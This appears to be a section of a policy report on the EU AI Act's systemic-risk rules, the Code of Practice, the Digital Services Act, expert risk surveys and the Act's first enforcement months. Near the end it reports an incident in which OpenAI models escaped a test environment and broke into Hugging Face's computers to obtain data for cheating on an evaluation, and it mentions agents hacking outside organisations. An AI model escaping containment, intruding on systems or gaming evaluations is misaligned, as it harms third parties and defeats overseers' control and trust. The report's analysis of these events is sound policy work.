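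According to Page, the good outcome depends on AI that works for its user and competition that stops any company from slanting the answers. The same cheap labour could also serve the state, as it already does in Chinese surveillance. Page compares this with East Germany, whose secret police needed about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Who benefits more will depend largely on who controls the systems and what data they can access.

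### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides expect AI to spread, some jobs to disappear and some companies to become very rich. They disagree about what happens next:

| What to observe | If people are losing influence | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of displaced workers after five years | Stays low while the economy grows | Mostly recovers in new kinds of work |
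| Public spending where wages supply less of the tax | Moves away from schools and health | Changes little |
| Laws on which most voters and AI companies disagree | Companies win more and more often | Shows no lasting trend |
| Decisions that staff must approve | Staff rarely overrule the AI, even when it is wrong | Staff find and correct its errors |
| Organisations that want to use less AI | Can't find people able to do the work | Switch back at a reasonable cost |

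The first row is the easiest to measure but the least decisive, because a government could support displaced workers generously while ignoring their views. The second and third test the link between income and political influence, on which the argument depends. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, neither of which ordinary labour statistics cover.

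Differences between countries would also be informative. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and stricter rules to produce a different result from America's looser approach. If European workers keep their income and influence without their countries falling far behind, competition is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues believe. If Europe abandons its protections to keep up, their argument becomes much stronger.

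The last row of the table matters most for whether a loss of influence would be permanent. A benefits office may have the legal right to stop using AI but no longer employ anyone who can assess a claim. A ministry could test for this by switching the system off for a week and counting the cases its staff complete.

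## The European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, a law published in July 2024, requires some AI companies to look for systemic risks and reduce them. The Act defines a risk as systemic only if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. If a ministry could no longer assess benefit claims without its software, the public would be at risk even if the software were crude, but the definition would not cover crude software. Nobody has measured whether the rules prevent harm, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them only since August 2026.

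The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). A system is a finished product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained program inside it. The duties on systemic risk fall on providers, the Act's term for the companies that make models.

### The definition phrase by phrase

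Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, examine the legal definition closely. Each of its main phrases raises a difficulty:

| Phrase | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | The risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Older models can do many of the same kinds of harm |
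| "significant impact on the Union market" | The risk matters to the EU's single market | Discrimination or a damaged election may have no clear price |
| "due to their reach" or to negative effects | Many people use the model, or it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | What is foreseeable depends on what the provider looks for |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | The risk can pass from the model into the products built on it | The provider may not know what those products do |

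The word "specific" narrows the law most, and Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read it. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of building a weapon with an older model's help and a 5% chance with the newest one's, and that both models wrongly reject 10% of qualified job applicants when employers use them for screening.

On the strictest reading, a kind of risk counts only if older models do not pose it at all, so neither example counts. On the middle reading, a risk counts if the newest models make it much greater, so the weapon counts and the hiring errors do not. On the broadest reading, a risk counts if it comes from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too, so both examples count.

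Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one fits the law best. The Commission's guidelines assume that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. A very high risk can therefore fail to count as systemic if it was just as high before. In the example, the hiring errors could affect millions of people without legally being a systemic risk.

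The phrase about the market could exclude even more. Hacker and colleagues argue that it should be read to cover harm to fundamental rights, because the EU's market is created by laws that protect those rights. The definition mentions fundamental rights, which supports their reading, but it still seems to require some effect on the market.

Comparing each model with the most advanced ones also makes the law's coverage unstable. A model could stop being covered because a competitor released a better one, even if the same people still used the old model for the same purposes.

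### Which models the rules cover and what providers must do

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to do that many. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power might cover a weaker model with a great many users, though Hacker and colleagues argue that such a model must still fit the definition, including the word "specific".

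Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Regulators presume that a company that signs and follows the Code is complying with the parts of the Act that the Code covers.

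Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about systemic risk, a provider identifies the risks, writes scenarios of how each could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for mistakes. If the risk is too high, the provider must not go ahead until it has fixed the problem, and it may have to restrict or recall a model already on sale. Qualified outsiders normally have to test the model as well. Before release, the provider sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

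The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. So a provider may have to report a violation of rights even if it never had to test its model for that risk.

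### What very large platforms must assess

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, already took a broader approach to systemic risk. It lists the risks that the largest platforms must assess but does not define the term. These risks include illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public security. Platforms must also consider gender-based violence, public health, and the protection and wellbeing of children and other users.

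| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Main measure of size | Computing used in training | Number of users |
| Fundamental rights and elections | Only if the risk fits the definition | Always |
| Effect on the EU market | Required | Not required |
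| How the risk spreads | From a model into products | From user to user |

Hacker and colleagues think the older law, the DSA, identifies systemic risk better. It still covers an old platform with enough users, however primitive the technology, and it requires platforms to consider how their own design, such as the software that recommends posts, spreads harm.

The two laws overlap when a company builds a model into a platform. On X, for example, the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. A recital of the AI Act, a passage explaining the law's purpose, presumes that a platform's DSA assessment also covers a model built into it, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform studies how it and the model increase each other's risks. A recommendation system can, for instance, show millions of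 people an abusive image caption written by the model that would otherwise do limited damage.

### How fundamental rights moved between the drafts

The first draft of the Code, from late 2024, listed six risks that every provider would have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; the automated use of AI in research; and discrimination at scale.

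Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), comments from a company that hosts AI models for others to share, objected that this list favoured remote dangers over likely ones. Its examples of likely dangers were a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code and errors by software that helps decide who gets unemployment benefits. It suspected that the list followed the largest developers' existing safety plans. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, because small developers use its site and would find it harder to meet demands designed around large ones. But its second example closely resembles the Dutch scandal, in which a very simple model did serious harm.

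In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that providers could choose to consider, saying that other laws dealt with them better. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that providers now had no incentive to assess these risks. Even outside evaluators would check only the risks that a provider had selected.

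*Civil society's urgent warning*, a 2025 letter to the Commission from groups including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, answered three arguments for the change. One was that the Code should follow companies' existing safety plans. The signatories replied that all but one of those plans failed to address human rights in any meaningful way. Another was that rights violations arise in finished products. The signatories replied that training also causes them, and that the Act gives the model's provider its own duty. They also rejected the argument that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. Legislators who had negotiated the Act had written separately that they never intended this. The legislators' account is good evidence of what they meant, but a court would start with the text, which contains the word "specific".

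The final Code of July 2025 is a compromise. It specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

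For all other risks, the provider draws up its own list. It must start from five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and draw on examples such as privacy, discrimination, free expression, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It then decides which of the risks on its list are systemic. This is somewhat stronger than the third draft, because a provider now has to consider risks to rights before it can drop them.

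Providers can still easily drop these risks. Suppose a provider finds that its new model prefers younger job applicants exactly as much as its old one did. It can reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the new model's capabilities, and then neither the provider nor an outside evaluator has to examine it further. The rules are also stricter for the four specified risks. For each one, the provider must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, but for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

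The four risks only partly match the harms in the earlier cases. Harmful manipulation would probably include a chatbot whose owner secretly slanted its answers to millions of voters. It would not obviously include Gemini's false answers about James Talarico, because Google was not trying to deceive anyone. Loss of control refers to people losing control of a model, so it doesn't cover a leader who uses obedient models to seize power. The Code mentions the concentration of power only among its examples.

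### Testing a model and watching a society

Critics of the Code think it is wrong to focus on the most advanced models. Weaker models have already caused serious harm. Hacker and colleagues cite apps that use image models far from the leading edge to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk, also depends only partly on how advanced a model is. In the persuasion experiments, extra training made a small, free model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

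One argument for a narrow rule is that providers can test for only some of a model's risks. Before release, a company can ask its model for help with a pathogen and have experts judge the answers. It cannot compare the same election with and without the model, or know which benefits offices will buy products built on it. The people who use a model know more about its effects, and other laws apply to them. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter also expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to concentrate on risks specific to the frontier.

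Providers have a limited view of society, but they can still assess some of their models' effects on it. The DSA requires platforms to assess their effects on rights and elections, even though they cannot rerun an election to compare results. The Code suggests studying a model's effects through surveys and community consultations. However, CDT cites an early analysis which found that platforms' first risk reports concentrated on what users posted and neglected the platforms' own design.

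The claim that other laws cover use is weaker. If a small company builds a hiring tool on a large provider's model, the AI Act makes the small company responsible only for the risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by giving its customers information. The small company cannot retrain a model that favours younger applicants. The provider can, but may not have to look for the problem. CDT also points out that the DSA applies to a provider only if it runs a very large platform or search engine, and that the EU's data protection law leaves much about AI models to be settled case by case.

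CDT also argues that some rights risks meet the narrow test. Research on dialect found that larger models could understand African American English better but be more prejudiced against its speakers. A provider that took this finding seriously would have to test its most advanced model for discrimination, even under the middle reading of "specific".

To keep the rules manageable, Hacker and colleagues propose that the law recognise that any model may pose a systemic risk, and state separately which companies have to act, using a threshold such as computing power or company size. This would spare small firms and save regulators' time without implying that small firms' models are harmless. Large providers could no longer justify ignoring a risk by saying that older models pose it too, although the change would not by itself make anyone assess the models of small firms.

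Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object more generally to treating risk as an objective property of a model, because someone has to choose which risks to name and measure. They argue that technical vocabulary hides this choice and pushes aside questions about rights and compensation. They discuss an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers to get data for cheating on an evaluation. News reports described a rogue AI, but an independent investigation found that several decisions people made when setting up the test contributed to the break-in.

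The Code partly avoids this criticism by listing the number of users and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. But the thresholds for requiring safeguards against the four specified risks depend on the model's capabilities. A provider can therefore meet these requirements without considering what happens to a person the model has treated unfairly.

### How experts rank the risks

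Several risks that the Code leaves to providers rank near the top in surveys of experts. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about the concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Only 22 people answered that round, and just two of them worked in industry. A question about democracy was also unlikely to produce answers about biological weapons.

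Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger survey in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In all, 272 experts took part, and each rated how severe the harm from risks in their own field would be over the next five years. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These were the five highest of 24 risks if companies and governments took no new measures:

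| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | Largely within the four specified risks |
| Competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not among its listed risks |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Specified |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | An example to consider |
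| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Specified if it is strategic manipulation, otherwise an example |

The gap between first and fifth place is only 0.05 points, so the order means little. The percentages are opinions, and "catastrophe" covers outcomes as different as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and the collapse of democracy worldwide. Even so, the survey supports the Code's choice of weapons and cyberattacks and makes its treatment of power look inconsistent. The experts rated centralised power almost exactly as severe as weapons. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Disinformation and influence followed at 22.1%, then the loss of consensus reality, which is close to what this report calls shared reality, at 21.6%.

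Neither result proves that the drafters chose badly. A provider can't test a model for competition between companies, however dangerous that competition is. But Saeri and colleagues also found that experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly all the risks, and rated users and the affected public the most vulnerable. That counts against leaving the protection of rights mainly to the businesses that build products on a model.

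### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict access to the EU market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

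On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests mark the end of a very cooperative period. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for.

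The break-in at Hugging Face tested the new system almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed it in July, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

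By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Code asks signatories to manage risks during development too. If the law doesn't apply until a model is on the market, a provider could keep its most powerful model for internal use and avoid the duties on systemic risk.

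The regulator is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Most of the experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed would probably also favor a larger staff, since they ranked enforcement resources above every other factor in keeping the Act effective as AI changes.

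### Delays to the rules on use

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postpones other parts of the Act. 高 gives the new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
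| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate |

The bans address one of the harms that civil society groups had wanted every provider to assess under the Code. But the delays undermine the argument that other laws cover how AI is used. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits, so the rules most relevant to the hiring and welfare cases will not apply for another year. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which national body would be its contact for enforcement. Only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

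In *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary for ALFIE, the policy scholar Philip Haynes attributes the amendments to a growing debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the rules for high-risk systems demand too much and that the Omnibus only delayed them without fixing them. Supporters of the rules can also object to the delay, because applicants and benefit claimants will wait longer for protection.

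### A treaty on rights and a call for red lines

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, has taken a different approach. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not depend on how advanced a model is. States that ratify it must manage AI's risks to all three and give people a way to seek a remedy. *Civil society's urgent warning* cites the convention as one of several frameworks that connect the way companies train models to risks to human rights.

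The convention is broader than the AI Act but much less forceful. It binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. Governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and they need not apply it to activities that protect national security. That exemption could cover facial recognition bought to suppress protest, even if its use harmed the human rights, democracy and rule of law that the convention protects. The convention also gives no international body the power to fine a company or recall a model.

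In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and called for agreed red lines, according to TechCentral's *UN warns AI could disrupt democracy itself* (2026). The EU's Code has a similar but weaker requirement. For each of the four specified risks, a provider must define at least one level of capability that its model has not reached and describe the safeguards it would need at that level. Each company sets these levels for itself, so two providers with equally dangerous models could act at different points. Red lines agreed by governments would be the same for every company and could also limit how those governments use AI.
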